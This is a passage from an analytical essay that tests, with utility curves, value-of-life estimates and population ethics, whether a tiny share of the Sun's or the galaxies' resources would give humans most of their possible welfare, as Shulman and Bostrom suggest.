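- log2(*x*) + *x*/10^9, which becomes almost a straight line in *x* when resources are far beyond a billion times today's average.

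For someone with 10,000 times the average, these formulas agree to within 0.00003 of a doubling. At the rate in the phone data, that is far less than a thousandth of a point on the happiness scale, so no survey of people alive today could distinguish the curves. Yet 0.01% of the Sun would give people 70% of the possible gain if the curve is exactly logarithmic, 98% if it flattens and less than 0.2% if it straightens. The point where the curves separate is arbitrary, and moving it to a million or a trillion times today's average would fit the data just as well.

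Statisticians often prefer the simplest curve that fits, which here is the logarithm. That is sensible for predicting how happy someone on $700,000 a year will be, but it is much weaker support for a prediction about resources billions of times larger. Researchers who use the logarithm don't generally claim that it holds that far. Killingsworth said in a Nautilus interview, *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), that he has good data up to around $500,000 a year and strongly suspects that happiness will keep rising "for a while". Shulman wrote in his 2014 post that logarithmic utility functions are convenient for economists but "clearly break down at extremes", and that returns very likely diminish at the high end. He seems to think that human welfare eventually flattens faster than a logarithm.

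Going further requires knowing why money makes people happier. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounts for 74% of the link between income and happiness, and trouble paying bills for 38% (the two overlap). Trouble paying bills ends at an income that many people already have. Control over one's life might keep increasing well beyond that income, especially if the added resources bought health or extra years of life, but there is no obvious reason it should increase by the same amount with each of the next 44 doublings.

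## Choosing the zero of the welfare scale

Even if every doubling of resources up to the whole Sun adds the same welfare, the logarithm alone does not determine whether one outcome is 90% as good as another. Suppose one person earns $10,000 a year and another earns $100,000. The base-10 logarithms of their incomes are 4 and 5, so the first person seems to have 80% as much welfare as the second. If we count in cents, the logarithms become 6 and 7, and the 80% becomes 86%. If we count in units of $10,000, they become 0 and 1, and the first person has no welfare.

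Changing the unit of income multiplies every income by the same number, which adds the same constant to every logarithm. The constant cancels when we subtract one person's welfare from another's, so someone with ten times the income is always one unit better off in base-10 logarithms, or 3.3 doublings. It doesn't cancel when we divide, so the ratio of their welfare depends on the unit of income. Similarly, a 20°C day is 10 degrees warmer than a 10°C day but not twice as warm, because zero Celsius is set at the freezing point of water.

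"90% as good" therefore means nothing until someone names a zero. The figures of 70% for the Sun and 89% for 10^22 Sun-like stars measure gains from a baseline, which is life today. In effect, they count the welfare of a present-day life as zero. That is a sensible way to find out how much of the possible improvement people would get, but Shulman and Bostrom say that the split may be 90% or more as *desirable* as humans having everything, which sounds like a comparison of totals. One of their three policies gives super-beneficiaries all the resources, and humans who received nothing would presumably die. If that outcome is 0% and humans having everything is 100%, a life like today's already counts for something. (Parties to a negotiation might prefer yet another baseline, namely what each side gets if the talks fail.)

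Measuring totals requires one more number. Let *h* be how many doublings the average life today stands above the zero point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The share is then worth *h* + log2(*fR*), the whole is worth *h* + log2(*R*), and the share delivers

1 − log2(1/*f*) / (*h* + log2 *R*)

of the total. Setting *h* to 0 gives the earlier formula. A larger *h* raises the percentage, because it adds the same amount to the share and the whole. For anyone who thinks that the average life today is bad, *h* is negative and 0.01% of the Sun is worth less than 70% of the whole.

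### Finding the zero with a lottery

Shulman's 2014 post on logarithmic income gives a formula that includes a zero:

welfare = *s* + log(income) − log(subsistence income).

Death and nonexistence count as zero, and *s* is the welfare of someone who has just enough to survive. Shulman uses base-10 logarithms and takes subsistence to be $120 a year. He ran his calculations with *s* at 0.5, 2.5 and 10, and did not try to settle its value, which he thought would be hard both empirically and philosophically.

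The choice makes a large difference to percentages even at ordinary incomes. In the 2008 data that Shulman used, the median person in the world lived on $1,385 a year, and someone richer than 99.5% of people lived on $66,666. The richer person is 1.68 units better off whatever *s* is. But the median person has 48% as much welfare as the richer one if *s* is 0.5, 68% if it is 2.5 and 87% if it is 10. (The value of *s* also affects how good it is to add new people instead of enriching existing ones.)

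To get a sense of *s*, Shulman imagines gambles between death and a higher income. Suppose that a woman can either live at subsistence for certain or toss a coin that will give her just under $38,000 a year or kill her. The higher income is 2.5 units above subsistence, since the logarithms are 4.58 and 2.08. If she considers only her own welfare and finds the two options equally good, then

*s* = ½ × 0 + ½ × (*s* + 2.5),

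and *s* is 2.5. Shulman's text gives her certain income as $200, but the arithmetic needs the $120 subsistence income. With $200, *s* would be about 2.1. If she would accept as much as a five-in-six chance of death for the higher income, *s* is only 0.5. If she would accept no more than one in five, it is 10.

Like the estimates of η from gambles, the method assumes that people are neutral towards risk in welfare itself. It also relies on intuitions about living on $120 a year, which few readers of economics blogs have done. Shulman thought evidence from the risks people actually take would improve on these intuitions, though it has its own flaws.

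### Finding it from the value of a statistical life

Workers usually want extra pay for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 workers wants $1,000 to accept an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an analysis of how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify, Jones (2023) uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

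If welfare is logarithmic in consumption, this ratio equals the distance from the zero point in natural-log units. Losing 1% of one's consumption lowers its natural logarithm by about 0.01, however rich one is. Someone who values a year of life at six years' consumption would give up about 6% of a year's consumption, or 0.06 units of welfare, to avoid a 1% chance of losing the year. One percent of the year's welfare is therefore 0.06 units, and the whole year's welfare is 6. Doubling consumption adds 0.693 units, so the average American life is about 8.7 doublings above zero. Jones sets the welfare of death at zero and adds a constant to the logarithm so that life comes out better than death. This constant has the same function as Shulman's *s*.

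$40,000 halved 8.7 times is about $100, so on these figures a life is worth living only above $100 of consumption a year. That threshold is slightly below Shulman's $120, which makes *s* about 0.1. With *s* that low, the woman in Shulman's example should accept a 97% chance of death to escape subsistence. It seems safe to assume that very few people would, and the most likely explanation is that the logarithm falls too steeply between an American income and subsistence.

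Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Population and Welfare* when they extended the method to 101 countries. They started with an official American value of $7.4 million per life in 2006, which makes a year of life worth 4.87 years' consumption, and used logarithmic utility to calculate this ratio for the other countries. In 2019 it ranges from just under 2 in Ethiopia to about 5 in the United States. The average across countries is 2.7, which puts consumption 3.9 doublings above the level at which life has zero value. When they halved the American value as a check, logarithmic utility implied that the average life had negative value in 67 of the 101 countries in 1960. To avoid this, they switched to a utility curve that bends less at low incomes.

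The averages for poor countries are extrapolated from American data, so they don't show how much people there value their own lives. Even the American figure is uncertain. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) keeps the $10 million value of a life but uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which makes the rest of a life worth about 180 years' consumption. Spread over 40 years, that is about 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life, or 6.4 doublings. Under logarithmic utility, the ratio should rise as people get richer, so the drop from six to 4.5 probably comes from reusing the same round number for the value of a life.

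The constant may also change over time. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer from values of a statistical life that Americans' lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed curve such as the logarithm implies roughly a doubling. Their estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, welfare has instead fallen by more than half. But if welfare did rise more than fivefold, a curve fitted to Americans today would mismeasure their grandparents' welfare.

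Pay for dangerous work measures how much people want to go on living, which may differ from how good their lives are. For example, parents may avoid risks for their children's sake. Adhami and colleagues assume that an American who would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life would need the same increase to accept a 1% chance of never having been born. They acknowledge that later years could be worth more than the average year because relationships and experience build up, or less because health declines.

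### The running example from different starting points

These uncertainties matter a great deal for judging whether very poor lives are worth living, but they make little difference to the percentages for a vast endowment. Going from today's resources to the whole Sun takes 44 doublings, so moving the zero by two or three hardly changes the result. The table shows the value of a 0.01% share as a percentage of the value of the whole, from several starting points. It treats a doubling of dollars as a doubling of energy. Starting from subsistence instead of today adds 6.4 doublings, based on Shulman's figure of about $10,000 for world output per person in 2008, which is 83 times $120.

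| Starting point | Doublings from there to the average life today | 0.01% of the Sun | 0.01% of 10^22 Sun-like stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life today | 0 | 70% | 89% |
| Zero point, from the 101-country average of Adhami and colleagues | 3.9 | 72% | 89% |
| Subsistence | 6.4 | 74% | 89% |
| Zero point, from the American figure of Jones | 8.7 | 75% | 89% |
| Zero point, if Shulman's *s* is 2.5 | 14.7 | 77% | 90% |
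| Zero point, if Shulman's *s* is 10 | 39.6 | 84% | 92% |

With the American figure, 0.01% of the Sun is worth about 75% as much as all of it. To reach 90%, the average life today would have to be about 89 doublings above zero, ten times as many as the value of a statistical life suggests. A year of life would then be worth about 61 years' consumption, and the value of a statistical life for the American in the earlier example would be nearly $100 million. If the endowment were 10^22 Sun-like stars instead of the Sun, 16 doublings would be enough. A generous but not absurd choice of zero can therefore justify Shulman and Bostrom's 90% if humans and digital minds divide galaxies, but not if they divide only the Sun.

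Some readers may find 89 doublings more plausible when the choice of zero is framed as a gamble. Someone with an average life could be offered an equal share of the Sun in exchange for accepting some chance of immediate death. If life today is 8.7 doublings above zero, winning would raise the total to 53 doublings, and the gamble is worth taking unless the chance of death exceeds 84%. If life today is 89 doublings above zero, the highest acceptable chance of death is one in three, and many people would refuse the gamble even at those odds.

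Their refusal doesn't show that 89 is right, though, because they also accept small risks of death for modest pay, which under the logarithm implies a value closer to 8.7. The two attitudes are easier to reconcile if people expect later doublings to add less than earlier ones, or if they dislike gambling with their welfare. Jones reports the more extreme result that, under the logarithm, a chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk of human extinction short of certainty. He finds this unappealing and notes that economists often prefer curves that flatten faster.

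### What happens near zero resources

At the other end, the logarithm falls without limit. Each halving of resources lowers welfare by the same amount, so someone who lived on a cent a year would be 20 doublings worse off than someone on $10,000, and someone who had nothing would be infinitely badly off. In reality, the person with a cent and the person with nothing would both die, so they would be equally badly off.

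This becomes a practical problem as soon as there is some chance of a catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society deciding how much to sacrifice now for people living about two centuries later. It has to estimate from limited evidence how widely future consumption might vary. Allowing for errors in the estimate makes extreme disasters more likely than they would be under a bell curve. As disasters get worse, their probability shrinks fairly slowly, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors grows exponentially. The product of the two has no upper limit, so the society should give up any amount of present consumption to guarantee a single unit in the future. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem" and proves it for the logarithm and for every other curve whose η stays above 0.

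To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a survival threshold, a level of consumption below which people die, and gives death a welfare of zero. He derives the threshold from the value of a statistical life. If η is 2, the threshold is 1% of present consumption when a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and 0.1% when it is worth 1,000 times. He doesn't think this solves the problem, because the right policy then depends heavily on a threshold that nobody knows how to set for a whole civilisation.

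Shulman uses the same repair when he ignores incomes between zero and subsistence because nobody can live on them. An alternative is to replace log(*x*) with log(1 + *x*), where *x* is a person's resources divided by some small reference amount. Welfare is then zero for someone who has nothing, and at high incomes the curve is almost exactly logarithmic. If the reference amount is one four-hundredth of today's average resources, life today is again about 8.7 doublings above zero, and 0.01% of the Sun is still worth 75% as much as all of it. Someone who has half of what they need to survive gets no welfare with a threshold and a little with log(1 + *x*). The threshold is more realistic here, since a person can't survive on half the food they need.

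Both repairs make having nothing finitely bad, which is necessary for comparing a small share with none. They also leave out lives worse than death, which people can have at any level of resources. The next table puts the zero point 8.7 doublings below life today and divides each share of the Sun equally among 8.2 billion people.

| Human share of the Sun | Doublings above zero | Fraction of the total |
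|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| One part in 20 trillion (today's resources) | 8.7 | 16% |
| One billionth | 23 | 43% |
| One millionth | 33 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 40 | 75% |
| 1% | 46 | 87% |
| Everything | 53 | 100% |

The first billionth of the Sun provides 43% of the total value. After that, each tenfold increase in the share adds only about 6 percentage points. Someone who expects 0.01% and values resources this way should care much more about the chance of ending up with nothing than about getting 0.1%. They should be willing to give up nine-tenths of their share to remove an 8% risk of losing all of it.

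The same arithmetic applies to how people divide the share among themselves. The average portion can be large even if some people get nothing, and the size of the human share makes no difference to them. If we judge by the sum of welfare, leaving one person in twelve to die with nothing would be about as bad as cutting everyone's portion to a tenth.

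## Repeating the calculation with other welfare curves

The standard welfare formula gives one curve for each value of η, and together these curves make up the constant-curvature family:

*u*(*x*) = (*x*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), with *u*(*x*) = log *x* when η is 1.

Here *x* is a person's resources as a multiple of today's average. *u*(1) is then 0, and *u*(*x*) is the gain over life today. With a higher η, extra resources lose value faster as people get richer.

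In the running example, 0.01% of the Sun gives each of 8.2 billion people 2 × 10^9 times today's resources, and the whole Sun gives them 2 × 10^13 times. The fraction of the possible gain is *u* at the first number divided by *u* at the second, and the 1 − η underneath cancels. For η = 0.9 and η = 1.26 the working is:

- ((2 × 10^9)^0.1 − 1) / ((2 × 10^13)^0.1 − 1) = (8.51 − 1) / (21.4 − 1) = 37%
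- (1 − (2 × 10^9)^−0.26) / (1 − (2 × 10^13)^−0.26) = (1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.0003) = 99.7%

The table repeats the calculation for other values. In its middle columns, one unit of welfare is what a person would gain today from doubling their resources.

| η | Gain from 0.01% of the Sun | Further gain from the rest of the Sun | Fraction of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 2 billion | 20 trillion | 0.01% |
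| 0.5 | 108,000 | 10.7 million | 1% |
| 0.75 | 1,110 | 10,100 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 105 | 179 | 37% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 30.9 | 13.3 | 70% |
| 1.15 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 1.26 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 2.0 | a billionth | almost 100% |

The fraction is 50% when η is 0.94 and 90% when η is 1.08. A government using the lower value to compare households would treat a pound as worth 1.92 times as much to someone with half the income, and one using the higher value would treat it as worth 2.11 times as much. That difference would change few decisions about roads or hospitals, but it determines whether Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is right for the Sun.

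Published estimates of η differ far too much to settle the matter. Chetty's mean of 1 gives 70%, and the 1.26 of Layard and colleagues gives 99.7%. In *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, Levy (2024) argues that η lies between 0.75 and 1.15, because values outside that range imply choices almost nobody would make. With η below 0.75, a person would turn down a certain $10 million for a 1% chance of owning all the wealth in the world and a 99% chance of ending up with a dollar. With η above 1.15, a person would rather have one dollar for certain than toss a coin for a cent or all the wealth in the world.

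Even this band allows results from 10% to 97%. Its upper limit also depends on how much worse it is to own a cent than a dollar, so it applies to galaxies only if η is the same for very poor people and for people with billions of times today's resources.

### Why the answer changes so fast around 1

Small differences in η compound. Each doubling adds 1.07 times as much welfare as the one before if η is 0.9, and 0.84 times as much if η is 1.26. The 44th doubling, the last one the Sun can supply, therefore adds 20 times as much welfare as the first if η is 0.9, and less than a two-thousandth as much if η is 1.26.

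If η is below 1, welfare eventually grows as a power of resources, and the fraction of the possible gain that a share *f* delivers approaches *f*^(1−η) as the endowment grows. With η at 0.9, 0.01% of the Sun delivers 37% of the possible gain, and 0.01% of 10^22 Sun-like stars delivers 40%, which is the limit. For any η below about 0.989, a 0.01% share can't deliver 90% of the possible gain, however large the endowment.

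If η is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling of 1/(η − 1) as resources grow, and a sufficiently large endowment brings the holder of any fixed share close to it. With η at 1.26, people reach 90% of that ceiling once they have about 7,000 times today's resources. For the whole population, that is roughly one three-billionth of the Sun.

The logarithm lies on the boundary between these two groups. It has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly than any positive power of resources, so the fraction slowly approaches 100% as the endowment grows. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen, 2009) extends the division to curves whose η varies. Whether welfare has a ceiling then depends only on η at high consumption. It has one if η stays above 1 there by some fixed margin, and none if η stays at or below 1.

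Jones finds the same divide in his model of AI and extinction risk. In one version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. With η at 1, people should keep using it until they are 55 times as rich. With η at 2, they should stop once they are 57% richer.

### Curves that change shape

η need not be the same at every level of resources. Economists often assume it is because that makes models of steady growth easy to solve, but Suen notes that even those models need a constant η only at high consumption. There is also reason to expect η to rise with consumption. Arrow and Priebsch's *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014) links a rising η to welfare that has both a floor and a ceiling. A floor requires η to be below 1 near zero resources, and a ceiling requires it to end up above 1. If having nothing is only finitely bad and having everything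 only finitely good, we should expect the logarithm to fit, at best, a middle range of resources.

The simplest curve with such a ceiling is logarithmic up to some level and then flat. If that level is two billion times today's resources or less, 0.01% of the Sun gives people everything they could gain. If it is a trillion times today's resources, the same share gives them 78% of what they could gain. The result is never below the 70% found with the plain logarithm, because flattening the curve only removes gains from the rest of the Sun.

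However, a ceiling alone does not make a small share sufficient. Under a satiation threshold, which economists write as min(*x*, *T*), welfare rises in proportion to resources until they reach *T* and then stops rising. Cramer used this form for ducats. With *T* at a million times today's resources, the share provides 100% of the possible gain, but with *T* at a trillion it provides only 0.2%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* similarly argues that if the ceiling is extremely high, the moral value of whole futures is close to linear over the range that humanity can affect.

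An η above 1 today does not prove that welfare has a ceiling, either. Under the curve ln(3.85 + ln *x*), η is 1.26 at today's average, the same as the estimate of Layard and colleagues, but it falls towards 1 as people get richer. Welfare then rises without limit, although extremely slowly, and 0.01% of the Sun gives 86% of the possible gain instead of 99.7%.

#### A small linear term

A curve can also look logarithmic at first and straighten later, if people want several things and each extra dollar spent on one of them is always worth the same. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people spend money on basics, such as food and shelter, and on simulations of themselves. Spending *x* dollars on basics is worth √*x*, while every dollar spent on simulations is worth 0.025. The next dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* is 400. Someone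 with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations.

The same method works for the Sun. Suppose ordinary goods have logarithmic value, and each unit of a second good adds a trillionth of the value of a doubling, where a unit is the average person's resources today. This preference for the second good is far too weak to show up in any survey.

One more unit of ordinary goods adds about 1.44/*x* doublings, the slope of log2(*x*). This falls to a trillionth of a doubling when *x* reaches 1.44 trillion, or about 7% of an equal portion of the whole Sun. People with less than that spend everything on ordinary goods, and people with more spend the excess on the second good. If people share 0.01% of the Sun, they never reach that point, and they gain the usual 30.9 doublings. If they share the whole Sun, they gain 40.4 doublings from ordinary goods and the equivalent of another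 18.6 from the second good, so the 0.01% share provides 52% of the possible gain. If the second good were a hundred times as valuable, still far too little for anyone to notice today, the 0.01% share would provide 1.5%.

A linear term also reverses the effect of a larger endowment. Under the plain logarithm, moving from the Sun to 10^22 Sun-like stars raises the fraction from 70% to 89%. With the trillionth-of-a-doubling term it falls from 52% to 0.01%, because even the share is then far past the switch. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate needs galaxies if welfare is exactly logarithmic, but galaxies are where the slightest linear preference does most damage to it. (Whether people have such a preference depends on what they would want the extra resources for.)

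#### New kinds of goods

Economist Philip Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* suggests another way for the curve to change. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists might correctly find that welfare approaches a ceiling as people get more horses, yet a middle-class person today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. The ceiling applied to the welfare people can get from horses alone, and new goods raised it.

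In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over *N* kinds of goods, and each kind has its own curve with η above 1, so total welfare has a ceiling proportional to *N*. Only goods that do something new count towards *N*, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't increase it.

The value of a tiny share depends heavily on whether its owners would have the same range of goods as the owners of the whole. They might, since a design costs almost nothing to copy and humans could use inventions that digital minds had paid for. If both groups had a thousand times as many kinds of goods and η were 1.26, the share would still deliver 98% of the possible gain, but the welfare people missed out on would rise from 0.02 to about 127 times the value of doubling resources today. If the range instead grew in proportion to a group's own resources, welfare would be linear in resources, since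 twice the resources would buy the same amount of each of twice as many kinds of goods.

### Which curves support which statement

The three statements about the share were that it brings a large gain over today, that it brings most of the possible gain, and that the remaining gain is small in itself. The table shows whether each one holds for 0.01% of the Sun.

| Welfare curve | Large gain over today? | Most of the possible gain? | Small remaining gain? |
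|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No (0.01%) | No |
| η = 0.9 | Yes | No (37%) | No |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Yes, but short of 90% (70%) | No |
| Logarithmic, with the weak linear good | Yes | Barely (52%) | No |
| Logarithmic, then flat beyond a million times today | Yes | Yes (100%) | Yes |
| η = 1.26 | Yes, but only six times the gain from doubling today's resources | Yes (99.7%) | Yes |
| η = 2 | Doubtful | Yes (almost 100%) | Yes |

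The doubtful entry follows from Jones's figures. He values a year of an average American's life at six years' consumption. If η is 2 and death counts as zero, welfare is 7 − 1/*x*, where *x* is now a multiple of average American consumption. The average American's welfare is 6, and no amount of resources can raise anyone's above 7. A present-day American life is worth 86% as much as one with an equal portion of the Sun, compared with 61% if η is 1.26 and 17% under the logarithm. Anyone who relies on a curve that flattens this quickly to show that 0.01% is enough for humans should also accept that the Sun's resources would add little to the welfare of people who already live like Americans.

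## Counting new people, copies and longer lives

The estimates of 70% and 75% for the Sun assume that the same 8.2 billion people divide the human share and live about as long as people do now. If the population can grow with its resources, total welfare grows linearly with resources, even though each person's welfare grows only logarithmically. Twice the endowment then supports twice as many people at the same standard of living, which is twice as good on the total view.

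Suppose that a group divides 1,000 units of resources equally and that each person's welfare is the natural logarithm (ln) of their resources, so a life on one unit has zero welfare. A person then gains one unit of welfare each time their resources are multiplied by *e*, about 2.72, which is 1.44 doublings.

| People | Resources each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 46 |
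| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 700 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total welfare is highest with 368 people. If the group had 10,000 units, the best number would be 3,679 people, again with 2.72 units each, and the total would be ten times as high.

The factor of 2.72 comes from weighing the welfare of new people against the loss to existing people. Adding 1% more people leaves everybody else with about 1% less, which under the logarithm lowers each person's welfare by 0.01 units however rich they are. If a life is worth 5 units, the new lives add 0.05 units per existing person, so adding them is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when a life is worth exactly one unit, which happens at *e* (about 2.72) times the zero point.

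Adhami and colleagues use the same trade-off to measure economic growth on the total view. They weight each percentage point of population growth by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, this weight equals the welfare of a life in natural-log units. By this measure Mexico, whose population tripled between 1960 and 2019, grew faster than Japan, where consumption per person rose sixfold. Since the weight is nearly 2 even in Ethiopia, their figures imply that a fixed amount of consumption there would produce more total welfare if more people shared it. They make no policy recommendations, because their method leaves out how extra people affect production.

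For the general case, let *N* be the population as a multiple of today's, and let *x*0 be the resources at which a life has zero welfare, as a fraction of today's average. Each person has *R*/*N* times today's average, so total welfare is

*N* ln(*R*/(*N x*0)).

The slope of total welfare with respect to *N* is ln(*R*/(*N x*0)) − 1, which is zero when *R*/*N* = *e x*0. Giving each person *e x*0 therefore maximizes total welfare whatever the size of the endowment, and the population is then *R*/(*e x*0). Each person has one unit of welfare, so total welfare is also *R*/(*e x*0), which is proportional to *R*.

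Using Jones's American figure, the zero point is about one four-hundredth of today's average resources, or 6 watts per person. The total welfare of a population free to expand is then highest at 16 watts per person. The Sun's whole output would support 2.4 × 10^25 people at that level, and 0.01% of it would support 2.4 × 10^21. Under Shulman and Bostrom's split, a human population free to expand therefore loses 99.99% of its possible total welfare, while a population fixed at 8.2 billion loses about 25%.

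The share would still be an enormous gain over today. An expanding population with 0.01% of the Sun would have about eight billion times the total welfare of 8.2 billion people who owned the whole Sun. But anyone who values human expansion in this way also has a reason to want the other 99.99%, and it is the same reason Shulman and Bostrom attribute to super-beneficiaries.

### Other curves and a survival minimum

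This result doesn't depend on utility being logarithmic. If *u*(*x*) is the welfare of someone with resources *x*, then *N* people who divide *R* equally have a total welfare of *R* × *u*(*x*)/*x*. The best *x* is the one that gives the most welfare per unit of resources, and it doesn't depend on *R*. Changing η from 0.9 to 1.26 raised the fraction from 37% to 99.7% for a population of fixed size, but the fraction stays at 0.01% for a population that can grow.

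Curvature does affect how well people live. For the standard curves, the best level is η^(1/(η−1)) times the zero point. This multiple is 2.4 when η is 1.26, 2 when η is 2, and 1.5 when η is 5. Dasgupta points out in *Birth and Death* that economists have long known this pattern. Maskin explains in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* that when the curve bends sharply, lifting people far above the zero point does little for them but greatly reduces how many can live.

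A survival minimum makes the formula more realistic. Let *m* be the least that a person can live on and *s* the welfare of a life at that level. Total welfare is then *N*(*s* + ln(*R*/(*N m*))). If *s* is below 1, the best amount to spend on each person is *m* × *e*^(1−*s*). If *s* is 1 or more, the best policy keeps everyone at the minimum, because resources above *m* do more good when they support additional people. This makes total welfare *sR*/*m*, which is again proportional to *R*.

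Shulman's three trial values of *s*, converted from base-10 to natural-log units, are about 1.2, 5.8 and 23. With any of them, the best income for everyone is his subsistence level of $120 a year. Jones's figures imply an *s* of only 0.2, which raises the best income to about $270.

For biological humans, the minimum probably matters more than the zero point, because a human body needs about 100 watts of food, not 16. If *m* is 100 watts and the zero point stays the same, *s* is 2.9 and everyone lives at the minimum. The Sun then supports 3.8 × 10^24 people, with less than half the total welfare of the earlier calculation. The 0.01% share supports a ten-thousandth as many people.

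Córdoba and Liu (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, using a model with parents, children and a fixed amount of land. They find that a planner who cares about all potential people would, in the long run, use newly discovered land to support more people, leaving consumption per person unchanged. The cost of raising a child determines that level of consumption, which is higher when children are more expensive. If the number of births is fixed instead, the new land makes everybody richer.

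### The repugnant conclusion

A world in which as many people as possible live on $270 a year resembles the one in the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". As Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) restate it in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, the conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

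The logarithm does not avoid Parfit's conclusion, which is about which population would be better, whatever resources each would need. Under the total view, enough people with tiny positive welfare still outweigh any given number of happy people. The logarithm only makes this a poor use of a fixed endowment, and the best population in the table is well short of the 1,000 people who would live at the zero point. Even this result depends on life having negative welfare near zero resources. With log(1 + *x*), which is never negative, total welfare keeps rising as more people divide the same endowment, even as each person's share shrinks to almost nothing.

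The problem remains even if one rejects the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that starts with a happy population, A. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, seems to make things no worse. Population B is the same size as this enlarged population but has slightly higher average welfare, equally distributed. B seems better than the enlarged population, so it must be better than A, even though its members are worse off than A's. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. Avoiding that result requires rejecting a step or denying that all populations can be compared.

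Some philosophers and economists accept, or at least tolerate, the repugnant conclusion. Zuber and 28 co-authors agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. Dasgupta replies to Parfit that if we have placed the zero point correctly, any life above it is good. Maskin calls this logic unassailable, but suggests that it may fail for a parent, who wants a child's life to be really good and might choose not to have a child whose life would be only slightly good.

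Dasgupta's reply seems right as a matter of definition, but it makes the location of the zero point very important. If η is 2 instead of 1, the American value of a life moves the zero point from about $100 a year to about $5,700 and puts the best level near $11,400. A world at that level would be much less repugnant, but the curve would also imply that a large part of humanity now lives lives that are bad for them. With either value of η, total welfare stays proportional to the endowment.

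### Giving new people less weight

Under a critical-level view, a new life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive level *c*. The quantity to maximise becomes *N*(ln(*R*/(*N x*0)) − *c*), and the best level of resources per person rises to *e*^(1+*c*) times the zero point. If *c* is the welfare of an average life today, the Sun's best population is 6 × 10^22 people with 2.7 times today's resources each. At that level, 0.01% of the Sun would support 0.01% as many people, so the share again delivers 0.01% of the possible value.

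Critical-level views also face a well-known objection. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, objects to versions on which lives below the critical level make the world worse, because enough people with fairly good lives would then be worse than a smaller number of people whose lives were full of suffering. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, thinks this conclusion is less serious than it appears and proposes a compromise.

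On number-dampened views, extra people count for less as the population grows. Suppose the value of an outcome is average welfare multiplied by *N*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1. The best level per person still doesn't depend on *R*, but total value grows only as *R*^*a*. If *a* is one half, 0.01% of the Sun delivers 1% of the possible value. For that share to deliver 90%, *a* would have to be about 0.011, so doubling the population at the same standard of living would add less than 1% to the value. Another problem with this kind of view, noted by Adhami and colleagues, is that adding people whose lives are slightly worth living can make an outcome worse.

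Average welfare is the extreme case in which *a* is zero. With today's population, 0.01% of the Sun is then worth 75% as much as the whole. But average welfare is highest when the endowment is divided among as few people as possible, and Maskin agrees with Dasgupta that this makes it an absurd guide to population size in simple models. By this standard, adding a few tormented lives can also be better than adding many lives that are good but below average.

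People who count only those already alive avoid all of this, since new people matter to them only through effects on existing people, such as the parents who want them. Dasgupta defends one compromise, in which each generation gives people who do not yet exist some weight, but less than existing people, and finds that it leads to a smaller population and a higher standard of living on Earth.

Giving new people less weight makes little difference when the endowment is vast. Suppose each new person counts for a millionth as much as an existing one. If the whole Sun supports 2.4 × 10^25 people, the new people together still count for tens of millions of times as much as 8.2 billion people who own the Sun. The 0.01% share would therefore still deliver almost exactly 0.01% of the possible value. The figure would return to near 75% only if the weight on new people were zero or extraordinarily small.

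### Longer lives, copies and faster minds

Counting only existing people doesn't guarantee the 75% if they can use extra resources to live longer. The algebra for one person is the same as for a population, with years in place of people. If someone has *E* units of energy and lives for *T* years, their lifetime welfare is *T* ln(*E*/(*T x*0)), where *x*0 is now the amount of energy that makes a year worth zero. Lifetime welfare is highest when they use *e x*0 a year, so 10,000 times as much energy gives them 10,000 times as many years of the same quality.

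Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case Where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, proved a more general version for a population of constant size that lives off an exhaustible resource and dies when the resource runs out. If future welfare counts as much as present welfare, the best plan uses the resource at a constant rate. At this rate, a year's welfare equals the amount of the resource used that year multiplied by the welfare that one more unit would add. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so survival time is proportional to the stock.

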